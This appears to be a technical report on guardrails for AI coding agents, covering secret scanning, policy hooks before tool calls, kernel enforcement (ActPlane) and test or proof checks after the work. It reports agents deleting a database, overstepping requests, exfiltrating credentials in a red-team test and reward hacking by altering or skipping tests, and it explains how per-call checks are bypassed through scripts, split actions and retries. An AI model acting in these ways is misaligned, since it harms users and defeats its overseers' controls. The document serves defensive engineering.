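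Tool results make the problem worse because an agent may run dozens of tools for each prompt. If a scanner has a 1% false-alarm rate and checks 50 harmless results in a session, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Block, redact or warn

In the example, a hook that blocks every flagged prompt stops 90 leaks and interrupts the team with 199 false alarms. That is one false alarm per hundred prompts, which many teams could tolerate. The bigger danger is that false alarms cause the same fatigue as approval prompts, so a developer who has just dismissed two of them may also dismiss a real warning.

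A hook can keep a pasted secret from the model only by blocking the prompt, because neither product documents a way for a hook to edit it. If the alert is correct, the developer can delete the secret and send the prompt again. If it is false, the developer has to reword a harmless prompt until it passes the scan, or turn the scanner off.

Redaction replaces the suspected secret with a placeholder and lets the work continue. Claude Code allows this for tool results, but in May 2026 Codex could only replace a whole result. If a Codex hook tried to edit an MCP result through the `updatedMCPToolOutput` field, Codex marked the hook as failed and passed the original result to the model. A redaction script that works in Claude Code can therefore leak the secret in Codex.

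A mistaken redaction disrupts work less than a mistaken block, but it can cause errors that are harder to spot. If the scanner mistakes a commit identifier for a key, the agent receives a placeholder and cannot look up the commit. If the agent reads a configuration file with a redacted password and later writes the whole file back, it may replace the password with the placeholder and break the application.

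A warning is the least harmful response to a false alarm, but it also gives the least protection when the secret is real. In the prompt example, the harness sends the secret while the warning is on the screen. A warning can still prompt the developer to replace the key, so it suits weak evidence such as high entropy alone. Blocking makes more sense for a match with a known prefix and a correct checksum, where false alarms are rare.

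### A vendor's hooks: ggshield

GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, includes hooks in ggshield, its command-line scanner. According to McDaniel, who works for the company, the hooks scan prompts, shell commands, file reads, MCP calls and tool outputs. They run before the model receives a prompt, before a tool runs and after the tool returns output. One command, `ggshield machine setup`, installs them for supported agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

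This covers most of the routes in the first table and saves a team from writing and maintaining a separate script for each product. The hooks still depend on the events each product provides. For example, ggshield cannot scan a web search if Codex does not fire an event for it.

McDaniel presents the hooks as deterministic controls, but a deterministic hook can still give wrong results. For example, a scanner that misses a certain kind of password will miss it every time.

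In the PocketOS incident, a coding agent deleted the company's database using a broadly privileged API token that it had found in an unrelated file. A hook that scanned file reads could have kept the token from the model, if the hook had recognised it. Scanning prompts would not have helped, because no one typed the token.

### GitHub's check at the push

GitHub scans for secrets on its own servers. Secret scanning searches repositories and raises alerts. Push protection checks a push before GitHub accepts it and rejects the push if it contains a recognised secret, unless the developer bypasses the block. Neither depends on the agent's harness, so both still work if a hook on the developer's laptop is broken or missing. However, the secret may have reached the model and its provider hours before the push.

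GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits for its annual report, *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leak secrets at twice the baseline rate. The agent may not be the cause, since its users may also work faster or on different kinds of projects. GitGuardian also found that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, so public counts miss many secrets.

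Writing for GitHub, Havens (2026) argues in *Secret protection must scale with software* that the tools that help developers write more software should also do more to protect it. GitHub offers its secret protection free for public repositories and has enabled push protection on them by default since 29 February 2024.

Truffle Security estimates that push protection roughly halved the rate at which the types of credential it recognises reach public code. The company scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, collected up to August 2025 to train language models, and kept only the credentials that still worked in July 2026.

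Of the working credentials, 51.8% were of types that push protection does not block by default. Push protection covered more than 200 token types from over 180 providers, chosen because their patterns are precise enough for automatic blocking. It covered Google Cloud service account credentials, the largest group with 69,041, but not the 51,067 MongoDB connection strings or the 33,343 Google API keys. GitHub treats connection strings and private keys as generic patterns, which an organisation has to switch on itself. The password detector from October 2026 came too late to affect these numbers.

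Truffle Security also found that the number of working credentials per million files rose from 3.72 in 2014 to 11.62 in 2025. Part of that rise may come from counting only keys that still work, since owners have had eleven more years to revoke a key from 2014 than one from 2025. The snapshot also contains no commit history, so the count leaves out keys that people deleted from the current files but never revoked.

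### Secrets saved by "don't ask again"

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro described a leak that neither prompt scans nor push protection had stopped. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in the file `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. The rule is often the full command, including any password in it.

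KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) describes a typical case. A developer asks Claude Code to look at a staging database. The model takes the password from the project's configuration and requests permission to run a command that starts with `PGPASSWORD=` followed by the password. The developer approves the command permanently, which puts the password in the settings file in plain text.

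Claude Code adds this file to the user's global Git ignore list to keep it out of shared repositories. That list applies only on the user's computer, so it doesn't help when somebody clones the project on another machine. It also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. According to KIberblick, Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about files such as `.env` but don't mention the product's own settings file.

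Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), the fullest account of the results, reports 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of 104,185 copies of Claude Code's settings file, or about 1% of the copies. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 in Git history, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts. The combined total is 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

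Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public host. It did not try to log in with any of these values, so the number that still worked is unknown. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was live. Apiiro sells security products and benefits from an alarming result, but its method is simple enough for others to repeat.

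The study also tested two popular open-source scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 files (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), but both flagged the same file in only 300 cases. The scanners use different rules, and running both raised the share of files flagged to 81%, leaving 215 that neither flagged.

These percentages are not general recall figures, because they count files instead of secrets and Apiiro's own search produced the list of files. Anything that all three methods missed is therefore absent. Apiiro also did not run the scanners on files without secrets, so the test provides no false-alarm rate. The sample is hard for scanners because 743 of the 1,379 secrets were passwords or tokens that Apiiro identified by the public host they came with. A password after `mysql -p`, for example, is hard for a scanner to distinguish from an ordinary word.

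A prompt scanner would have missed most of these leaks because the secrets were not in the developers' prompts. In KIberblick's example, the model finds the password in a file and writes it into a command. The developer approves the command with a click, which is not a prompt. The harness then writes the settings file itself, so there may be no file-edit event to scan either.

A `PreToolUse` hook on shell commands might have caught such secrets, because it receives the full command before anyone approves it. It would need rules for passwords in command lines as well as for known key formats. A scan of the agent's folders before each commit would catch what the hook missed. Developers can also avoid the problem by using an environment variable in the command, so the saved rule contains `$DB_URL` instead of the password.

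Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 7 November that the product had not removed secrets from saved rules and that his team was looking at ways to prevent leaks, including a basic secret scan. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) quotes him as saying that the files appeared in public because people had created and committed them manually. Apiiro found that Claude had co-authored commits that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories. Both can be true, since a person may have added the file first and Claude may have committed later changes.

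A user had already reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, and TechSpot writes that this report and later ones closed automatically after 60 days without activity. In April 2026, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covered a similar finding by the security company Lakera. Lakera found the settings file in published software packages, where it can end up without any push to GitHub.

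### Why a leaked secret needs replacing

Deleting a leaked secret does not make it safe again once it has left the developer's machine. A secret sent to the model has also reached the provider. A secret committed to a repository stays in the commit history, and in every fork and clone, after someone deletes the file. Apiiro found 211 forks of 74 repositories that still contained the same secrets as the originals.

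The owner therefore has to issue a new key and revoke the old one, and should do so before cleaning up the files. Rewriting a repository's history can take days of coordination, and the old key would keep working during that time for anyone who had copied it.

Many owners leave leaked secrets public or working for months or years. In Apiiro's sample, half of the files with secrets had been public for more than 217 days. The working credentials in Truffle Security's study had a median age of 784 days, and one Amazon Web Services key dated from 2009. GitHub forwards some leaked tokens to the services that issued them, but it doesn't require those services to revoke them. Even GitHub took nine months to clear the open secret alerts in its own repositories.

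## What can a check before an action stop, and what does it miss?

A check before an action can stop a tool call if the harness passes the call to it and its rules forbid the call. It misses calls to tools that trigger no event, forbidden actions its rules don't match, and anything a permitted command does once it is running. Permitted commands are the biggest problem for coding agents, because one shell command can start a program that does almost anything.

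### How a check decides

To decide whether to allow, deny or change a tool call, the check compares the tool's name and arguments with a policy, which is a set of rules. For the agent working on `auth.ts`, a team's policy might work like this:

| Tool call | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shell: `npm test` | None applies | No objection |
| Shell: `git push` | Only people push | Deny, with the reason |
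| Edit to `deploy.yml` | Agents leave deployment files alone | Deny, with the reason |
| Shell: `npm install jose` | New packages may not run scripts during installation | Rewrite, adding `--ignore-scripts` |

Most vendors use some version of this design. In Vibe, Mistral AI's coding agent, a pre-tool hook runs before the permission prompt and allows the call unless it returns a denial. Vibe skips the remaining hooks after the first denial, whereas Claude Code and Codex start all matching hooks at the same time.

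The policy in the table is a denylist, which blocks the actions it lists and allows all others. An allowlist allows only the actions it lists. Allowlists are safer because a missing entry stops the agent from doing something useful, which someone is likely to report, while a missing entry in a denylist can let the agent do something harmful. But allowlists are hard to write for a shell, where an entry as ordinary as "python" permits nearly anything.

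What a check can stop also depends on the form of the tool's arguments. A payment tool has a field for the amount, so a rule can compare that number with a limit. A shell command is a small program written as text, and many different commands can have the same effect, so a rule that searches the text covers only the ones its author thought of.

### An allowlist against persuasion

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes an allowlist called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities, such as reading files or making payments, and the limits on each. Separate "policy packs" hold the rules for each type of action. Before every tool call, a hook runs these steps:

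1. It denies the call if the passport has expired or somebody has suspended it.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list the capability.
3. It looks up the policy pack for that capability and denies the call if there is none.
4. It denies the call if the issuer verified the agent's owner less thoroughly than the pack requires.
5. It compares the arguments with each rule in the pack and denies the call if any rule is broken.
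6. It allows the call, or refers it to a person if the passport requires approval.

The reference software does not yet implement the referral to a person. The rules can only compare numbers and look up values in lists, so a check always finishes and returns the same result for the same input. No model takes part in the check, so an attacker who manipulates the agent's model still has to get past the rules.

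Uchibeke tested this with a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The contest had five levels, with a $5,000 prize for the hardest. At the easiest level, the policy allowed any recipient and high amounts, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Nearly all the others failed because the model refused to request the transfer. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

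The 0% is much less impressive than it looks because the hardest level's policy, which Uchibeke describes as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", gave the agent no permission to transfer money, however persuasive the attacker was. The contest confirms that persuading the model didn't change the policy's decision, but it doesn't show how well an allowlist works for an agent that has to make some transfers and refuse others, as any useful agent must. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke's company runs the system.

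The contest covered only banking, as Uchibeke acknowledges, so the results may not carry over to coding agents either. A bank transfer has an amount and a recipient, while a coding agent mostly sends shell commands and file edits.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The median check took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting the network trip, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine. Local checks would take about nine seconds in a session with fifty tool calls.

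The design is meant to fail closed, so a call stops if the policy service is unavailable. But in Claude Code, the passport check runs as a `PreToolUse` hook, and if the hook crashes, the call goes through unless the team has changed the default.

Uchibeke also notes that the system evaluates each call by itself. An attacker could split a large transfer into several small ones that each stay under the limit. Similarly, a coding agent can leak a password by reading a configuration file and then contacting an outside server, even though each action may be fine on its own.

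### Checking the packages an agent adds

A narrower check can look up the facts it needs. When coding agents choose third-party packages for a project, they often pick a version they remember from training, which may have security holes that later releases have fixed. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a hook that compares each choice with the package registry, the public index that package managers download from.

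YUL runs when the agent is about to write a manifest, the file that lists a project's packages (such as `package.json` for JavaScript), or run an install command that names a version. It blocks any version older than the latest release and any range of versions that excludes the latest. It also blocks packages that don't exist, because models sometimes invent package names and an attacker can publish malware under an invented name. The denial message includes the version to use, for example numpy 2.5.4 instead of 1.26.4, and the agent tries again.

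The researchers wrote 60 tasks across six package ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning packages. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs in total. The table leaves out runs in which the agent didn't add the expected package.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
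|---|---|---|
| Runs with an outdated version, without YUL | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| Runs with an outdated first choice, with YUL | 42 of 144 (29%) | 54 of 148 (36%) |
| Outdated choices that YUL corrected | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

GitHub Actions and Maven, a package system for Java, account for 83 of the 91 corrections. GitHub Actions has no install command to look up the newest version, and without YUL both agents chose an outdated version there in every run. In npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, neither agent chose an outdated version, mostly because the install tools find the latest release automatically.

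In two of the five failures, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a prompt injection because it recommended a release newer than anything in the model's training data. DeepSeek raised this suspicion in eleven runs, while Opus never did. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harnesses. Claude Code's system prompt instructs the model to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user, but OpenCode returned YUL's text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. The wording and labelling of a denial can therefore determine whether the agent acts on it.

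In two Opus runs, the agent declared the package in a part of the manifest that YUL does not read. In the remaining run, Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility. The researchers say YUL guarantees that agents never use outdated packages, but it can guarantee this only for the formats it can read. Some manifests are programs, and YUL would have to run them to learn which packages they declare.

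The newest version isn't always the right one, either. The study counts a run as corrected if the manifest ends up with the latest release, whether or not the project still works. YUL also doesn't check whether a release is malicious, so if an attacker takes over a popular package and publishes a bad update, YUL will steer agents towards it until the registry removes it. Some teams wait several days before adopting any new release, and YUL's rule would work against that precaution.

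Other checks, such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, block the installation of packages listed in a malware database. Sharma and colleagues also describe a hook by Bagmar and Saraf that rejects install commands for misspelled, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages and caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. The hook doesn't check manifests, so it would miss a package that the agent adds by editing the manifest directly.

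### When a model judges the action

There is a definite answer to whether a package version is current, but no list of commands can determine whether "clean up old branches" includes the branches on the remote server, because that depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* suggests prompt and agent hooks for decisions like the second.

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviours before they happen. An overeager agent goes beyond what the user asked for, as with the remote branches.

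This number probably comes from Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions, in which the reviewer missed 17%. If so, it is imprecise, because with a sample that small the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The 89% from Anthropic's study with paid testers measures something else, because the commands in that study were plainly dangerous.

A catch rate of 83% is useful, but an agent that keeps trying may still get a harmful action past the reviewer. If the reviewer judged each attempt independently, an agent that tried three harmful approaches would get at least one through 43% of the time. That figure may be too high, because a reviewer that recognises one version of an action will probably recognise a similar one. The risk from repeated attempts is still why a reviewer should take earlier denials into account, and why Anthropic says that model-based defences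 cannot stand alone.

Judging intent also fails when a user unknowingly passes on a harmful instruction. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One of the setup steps told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user gave the instruction. Limits on which files and networks the agent could reach would have stopped the theft without anyone having to judge the request.

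A fixed rule would have worked here too, if someone had thought to forbid reading the credentials folder and the agent had used a tool that the rule covered. Fixed rules suit actions that are wrong whatever the user wants, while a model is more useful for actions that are right in one session and wrong in another.

### What a permitted command does next

Both kinds of check depend on the request that the harness gives them. When the model's tool call is `npm test`, the hook receives that command. The test runner may then start dozens of other programs, none of which go through the harness's permission check.

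Suppose the team forbids agents to commit code, and a hook searches shell commands for `git commit`. The project has a release script that updates the version number and commits the change. If the agent runs that script, the hook allows it because the command doesn't contain `git commit`. The agent may just be following the project's release instructions, with no intent to evade the rule. Uchibeke cites guidance from NVIDIA that controls inside an application can no longer track what happens once it starts another program.

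A hook can open the script and search it, but the script may call another script or a compiled program. Each extra layer makes the check slower and less reliable.

In its documentation from May 2026, OpenAI calls the pre-tool hook in Codex "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. The hook also misses web searches and some shell calls.

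It is unclear whether those gaps have closed. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* that two releases in late August closed the last gaps in the hook system, referring to gaps in the timeline of a turn. One release added an event for when the user interrupts the agent. The other let extensions (add-ons that run inside Codex) change what an MCP server returns before the model receives it. Neither brings web searches or complex shell calls under the pre-tool hook.

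Some teams accept the gap. *0005 codex hook enforcement gap*, serpro69's design record for an open-source project, documents one such decision. The project's hooks can keep Claude Code away from certain files, but Codex hooks cannot intercept Codex's file-reading tool.

A team can test a hook's coverage by logging every call the hook receives and comparing the log with what the agent did. DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, which starts from a file edit that a guardrail missed, recommends testing which tools the rules cover, what input the hook receives and what changes on disk.

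Each type of gap has a defence that doesn't depend on the pre-tool hook:

| Gap | Example | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool triggers no event | A web search | Egress control, or switching the tool off |
| Another tool does the same work | A shell command changes a protected file | Sandbox limits on the file itself |
| A permitted program performs the action | A release script makes a commit | Enforcement in the operating system |
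| Harmless steps add up to harm | Reading a password, then contacting a server | A check that keeps track of earlier steps |
| The action is permitted but its content is bad | An edit introduces a bug | Tests and review afterwards |

For a push, a scoped credential also works. A local commit contacts no outside service, so a credential cannot stop it.

### What teams actually ask of their agents

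How much these gaps matter depends on the rules that teams want to enforce. *ActPlane* surveys instruction files in 64 popular code repositories as of 23 May 2026. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. The repositories are mostly recent AI-agent projects, so the results may not apply to an ordinary company's code.

Sixty-four percent of the statements were policies, meaning they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The others described the project. The researchers then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a program would need to observe to check them.

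| What a program must observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it can observe | 17% | Explain your reasoning before you make changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| A single action | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several actions | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

So a program could in principle check 83% of the policies. A pre-tool hook can check many of those that involve a single action. It can also check some that concern file contents, because it receives the proposed edit. For instance, Vaughan describes a Codex hook that sends each edit to a secret scanner on an MCP server before the file changes.

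The 16% of policies that depend on several actions are harder to enforce, and 81% of the repositories had at least one. To enforce "Run all the tests before committing", a check needs a record of whether the tests ran and passed, and whether anyone has changed the code since. A hook script could save this information in a file between calls, but it would still miss tests and edits that happen inside other programs.

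Most rules also leave out details that a program needs. Only 26% of the checkable policies named every command and path involved. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "all the tests", and the remaining 9% depended on the current task, as in "unless the user asks for it". One list of fixed rules for all of a company's projects can therefore cover only about a quarter of what its teams want to enforce, and somebody has to translate the rest for each project.

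### Enforcement in the kernel

The survey led to ActPlane, a system that moves the check from the harness to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to start another program, open a file or use the network. A commit therefore looks the same to the kernel whether the agent requested it directly or a script made it.

The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small checking programs into the kernel. The agent translates a project's written instructions into short rules, and a compiler turns them into a form that these programs can apply. For `auth.ts`, the rule about testing would look roughly like this:

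```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.ts"
  because "Run npm test, then commit."
```

The `source` line labels the Claude Code process. The kernel passes the label to every program that Claude Code starts, and to the programs that those start, so a release script carries it too. If a labelled program runs `git commit`, the kernel checks whether `npm test` has finished successfully since the last change to a TypeScript file. If it hasn't, the kernel kills the commit process, and the agent receives the text after `because`.

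A rule can also use `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message. When the researchers had a model translate 607 policies from the survey, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent.

Labels can also track data. A program that reads a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, picks up a label for that file. Any file the program then writes gets the same label, and so does any program that reads the new file. A rule can forbid any program with the label from using the network, which stops the password leak that a check on single calls would miss.

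The drawback is that labels spread. A program keeps the label even if it never uses the password, so the kernel may block harmless connections later in the session. The researchers suggest starting a new process to clear the labels.

ActPlane lets an agent write rules for itself, but loads the organisation's rules before the agent starts. The agent can then add restrictions but cannot remove or weaken any. If an attacker takes control of the agent, only the rules loaded beforehand offer protection. The rules an agent writes for itself help it follow instructions, but they provide no security if the agent is working against its user.

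### How ActPlane compared with checks on tool calls

The researchers chose 38 rules from 15 repositories and had a model generate five recorded sessions for each. Two of the five followed the rule and three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script and one through a file that appeared harmless. This gave 76 compliant sessions and 114 violations. An agent then continued each session for up to five more steps, and a model judged whether the agent ended up following the rule.

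| System | What it checks | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns, as in a typical hook | Each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | Data passing between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operations in the kernel | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Operations in the kernel | 86 | 18 |

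The paper summarises this as 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations resolved. The 3.2 comes from comparing ActPlane with a version of itself that gives no explanations. ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as each of the three systems that check tool calls.

Even that range depends on the mix of sessions. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the ones that check tool calls caught almost no violations when a harmless-looking file hid the action. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design. If indirect violations are rarer in everyday work, ActPlane's advantage will be smaller.

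Without the explanations, ActPlane still detected 75% of the violations, compared with 77% for the full version. But the agent went on to follow the rule in only 31% of the detected cases, against 98% when it received an explanation. The two versions are therefore nearly equal for a team that only wants to stop the forbidden action, but a team that wants the agent to run the tests and then commit needs the explanations. ActPlane relies on the harness's hooks to deliver them, so kernel enforcement does not replace hooks.

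The prompt filter did only slightly better than text patterns, so interpreting the request did not make up for seeing only the request. The filter's results also changed much more than those of the fixed-rule systems when the researchers repeated the test with a different model.

ActPlane still missed about a quarter of the violations and disrupted about a quarter of the compliant sessions. Most of these errors occurred because a model translated instructions into rules that were too narrow or too broad. The researchers then showed that model the 28 violations ActPlane had failed to resolve and let it revise the rules, after which ActPlane resolved 26 of them. They tested the revised rules on the same sessions that had prompted the revisions, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new ones.

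The checks slowed work only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's session took 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, so few users would notice.

Two further tests used complete tasks. On 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised scores for doing what the user asked by 9.9 points, but scores for following rules by only 2.8. Without ActPlane, an agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 office and administration tasks designed to tempt it into doing so. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of those 106 (74%), using rules that a model had written from the task description alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

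### What the kernel cannot check

ActPlane is designed to enforce only policies about actions, which make up 45% of the policies in the survey. A program could in principle check 83% of the policies, but that includes the 38% about file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect.

A rule that matches a command's name also misses a different program that does the same job. The kernel still handles that program's file and network operations, so a rule about the protected file or network destination is harder to evade than one about the command. However, an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch off every rule.

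ActPlane failed to stop 28 unsafe tasks, including some whose effects were outside the kernel's reach, such as a harmful chat message or a change inside a separate service like a database. The kernel can detect that an agent connects to a database but not which records it deletes, so the database has to limit what the agent can delete through the permissions on its credential.

ActPlane also requires Linux, so the many developers who run their agents on a Mac or Windows computer would need to run them in a Linux virtual machine or container to use it.

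For rules about file contents, the researchers recommend linters and static analysers, programs that check code for errors and style problems without running it.

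## What can a check after the work establish?

A check after the work can establish that the work passed when the check ran. A pass is stronger evidence that the agent did what the user wanted if the check closely matches the request and the agent could not tamper with the check.

A team can check the agent's work after each tool call with a `PostToolUse` hook, which can report a fault but not undo the action. It can also check the work at the end of the turn with a `Stop` hook, which can send the agent back to work.

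### After each tool call

`PostToolUse` suits quick checks on edits. In an example from Anthropic, a linter runs whenever Claude Code writes or edits a file. If the agent leaves out a bracket in `auth.ts`, the model receives the linter's error with the result of the edit and can add the bracket in the next step. The broken file is on disk in the meantime, which rarely matters. A push or a database command has already taken effect by the time the check runs, so the same kind of report mostly helps whoever has to clean up.

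A hook that matches only the file-editing tools doesn't run when a shell command rewrites a file. Claude Code's separate `FileChanged` event fires when a watched file changes on disk, whatever changed it. A team can also run its hook after every successful tool call and have the script use Git to find which files changed.

Checks at this point should allow for half-finished work. Suppose the agent renames a function in `auth.ts`, then updates the six files that call it, one at a time. The tests may fail after each of the first six edits, even if the agent's plan is sound. Running the full test suite after every edit would slow the agent down and send the model six reports about a problem it is already fixing.

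### A test run at the end of the turn

The full suite fits better in a `Stop` hook. This script works in Claude Code, and its exit codes and output are also compatible with Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026.

```bash
#!/bin/bash
RETRIED=$(jq -r '.stop_hook_active')

if OUTPUT=$(npm test 2>&1); then
  exit 0
fi

if [ "$RETRIED" = "true" ]; then
  echo '{"systemMessage": "The tests still fail after a retry."}'
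  exit 0
fi

echo "$OUTPUT" | tail -n 20 >&2
exit 2
```

Suppose the agent has edited `auth.ts` but one test still fails. The model replies that it has finished, and the harness runs the script. The `stop_hook_active` flag is false, because no `Stop` hook has extended this turn yet. The script prints the last 20 lines of the test output and exits with code 2, and the harness gives those lines to the model as the reason to continue.

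The model edits the file again and tries to finish a second time. The flag is now true. If the tests pass, the turn ends normally. If they fail, the script lets the turn end anyway and warns the user.

Without the flag, the script would keep sending the agent back while the tests failed, even if they could not pass, for example because they need a database that isn't running. Claude Code ends the turn after eight continuations in a row, but the count resets whenever the model calls a tool, so an agent that keeps editing and failing may never reach that limit. A team that wants to allow several retries should therefore have the script count them.

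The hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the turn or an API error ends it. It also runs too late to block anything the agent pushed earlier in the turn, which is why ActPlane's example rule requires the tests to pass before a commit.

Claude Code offers a similar check for agents that work through a list of tasks. Anthropic's sample script for the `TaskCompleted` event runs `npm test` and, if the tests fail, stops the agent from marking the task as complete.

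### What a pass means

If `npm test` exits with code 0, the test command reported success on the files as they were when it ran. An agent can get that result in several ways. Suppose a test in the `auth.ts` project fails because sessions last an hour instead of 30 minutes.

| What the agent changes | Result of `npm test` | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| The code that calculates the expiry time | Pass | Sessions that expire on time |
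| The expected value in the test | Pass | The old bug, and a test that now requires it |
| The test's status, to "skipped" | Pass | The old bug, with no test for it |
| The code, with a special case for the test's input | Pass | The old bug for every real session |

The last three are examples of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The name comes from model training, where passing a check earns a reward.

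The same edit would be legitimate in a project where the company had decided that sessions should last an hour, because the test would be out of date and the agent would be right to change it. The test command returns 0 whether or not the edit is legitimate. Work done in good faith can also pass the tests and still disappoint the user if nobody wrote a test for what the user cared about.

### How retries weaken a check

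A check that sometimes accepts bad work becomes less reliable when the agent can keep trying. Suppose a bad attempt passes 5% of the time, the agent cannot do the task, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n bad attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a check wrongly passes 5% of bad attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent bad attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The loop ends at the first pass, so the turn ends with that bad attempt.

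| Chance that one bad attempt passes | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts | After 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

A pass is weaker evidence of good work on tasks the agent fails more often. If a check accepts every good attempt and 5% of bad ones, and half the agent's attempts are good, bad work makes up about 5% of what the check accepts. If only one attempt in twenty is good, that share rises to 49%.

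Real attempts depend on each other, which can lower or raise the risk. An agent may make the same mistake every time. In the extreme case, a check always misses that mistake on 5% of tasks and always catches it on the rest, so ten attempts are no more likely to pass than one.

The output of a failed test helps the model do the task, but it also helps the model pass that particular test, so later bad attempts are usually more likely to pass. If a bad attempt's chance of passing rises by five percentage points each time, from 5% on the first attempt to 50% on the tenth, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 97%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or blocked from easier paths. An agent whose work is repeatedly rejected is in that position.

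### When the validator is a proof checker

Retries do much less harm when the check accepts almost no bad work. The strongest example comes from formal verification, where people write mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification and a proof assistant checks every step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system in which Claude Code writes these proofs and the proof assistant Coq checks them.

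They also designed the Harness Hook Language, a small language for writing the checks. It compiles to Claude Code hooks and a Python program that drives the agent. In a simplified version of Aria, five checks surround each attempt to prove a lemma (a single mathematical statement).

| When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|
| Before an edit | Rejects imports of new modules |
| Before an edit | Rejects shortcuts such as `Admitted`, which makes Coq accept a lemma without a proof |
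| Before a shell command | Blocks commands that build the project or delete files |
| At the end of the turn | Checks the project's style rules |
| At the end of the turn | Has Coq check the proof, and confirms that the target lemma is still there and unchanged |

If Coq rejects a proof, Aria gives the agent the line that failed, the error and what remained to prove at that point. It also stops any proof step that runs for more than 300 seconds. The agent can retry up to 30 times in the same session, so it keeps a record of its earlier attempts. The style check comes last so that the model can look for a working proof first.

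The main test used Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The researchers deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas, and Aria proved all of them again, 79% on the first attempt. The hardest lemma took 28 retries. The agent had no network access or Git history from which to recover the originals.

Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and 318 about regular languages. Earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight of the regular-language lemmas. In Lean, another proof assistant, Aria proved 72 lemmas that had no existing Lean proofs. It proved every lemma in these four sets.

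Coq's check of a proof doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it, so the proof found on the 29th attempt is as valid as an early one. Feedback makes a valid proof easier to find, but it doesn't make Coq accept an invalid one. With an ordinary test suite, by contrast, success on the 29th attempt would be a reason for suspicion.

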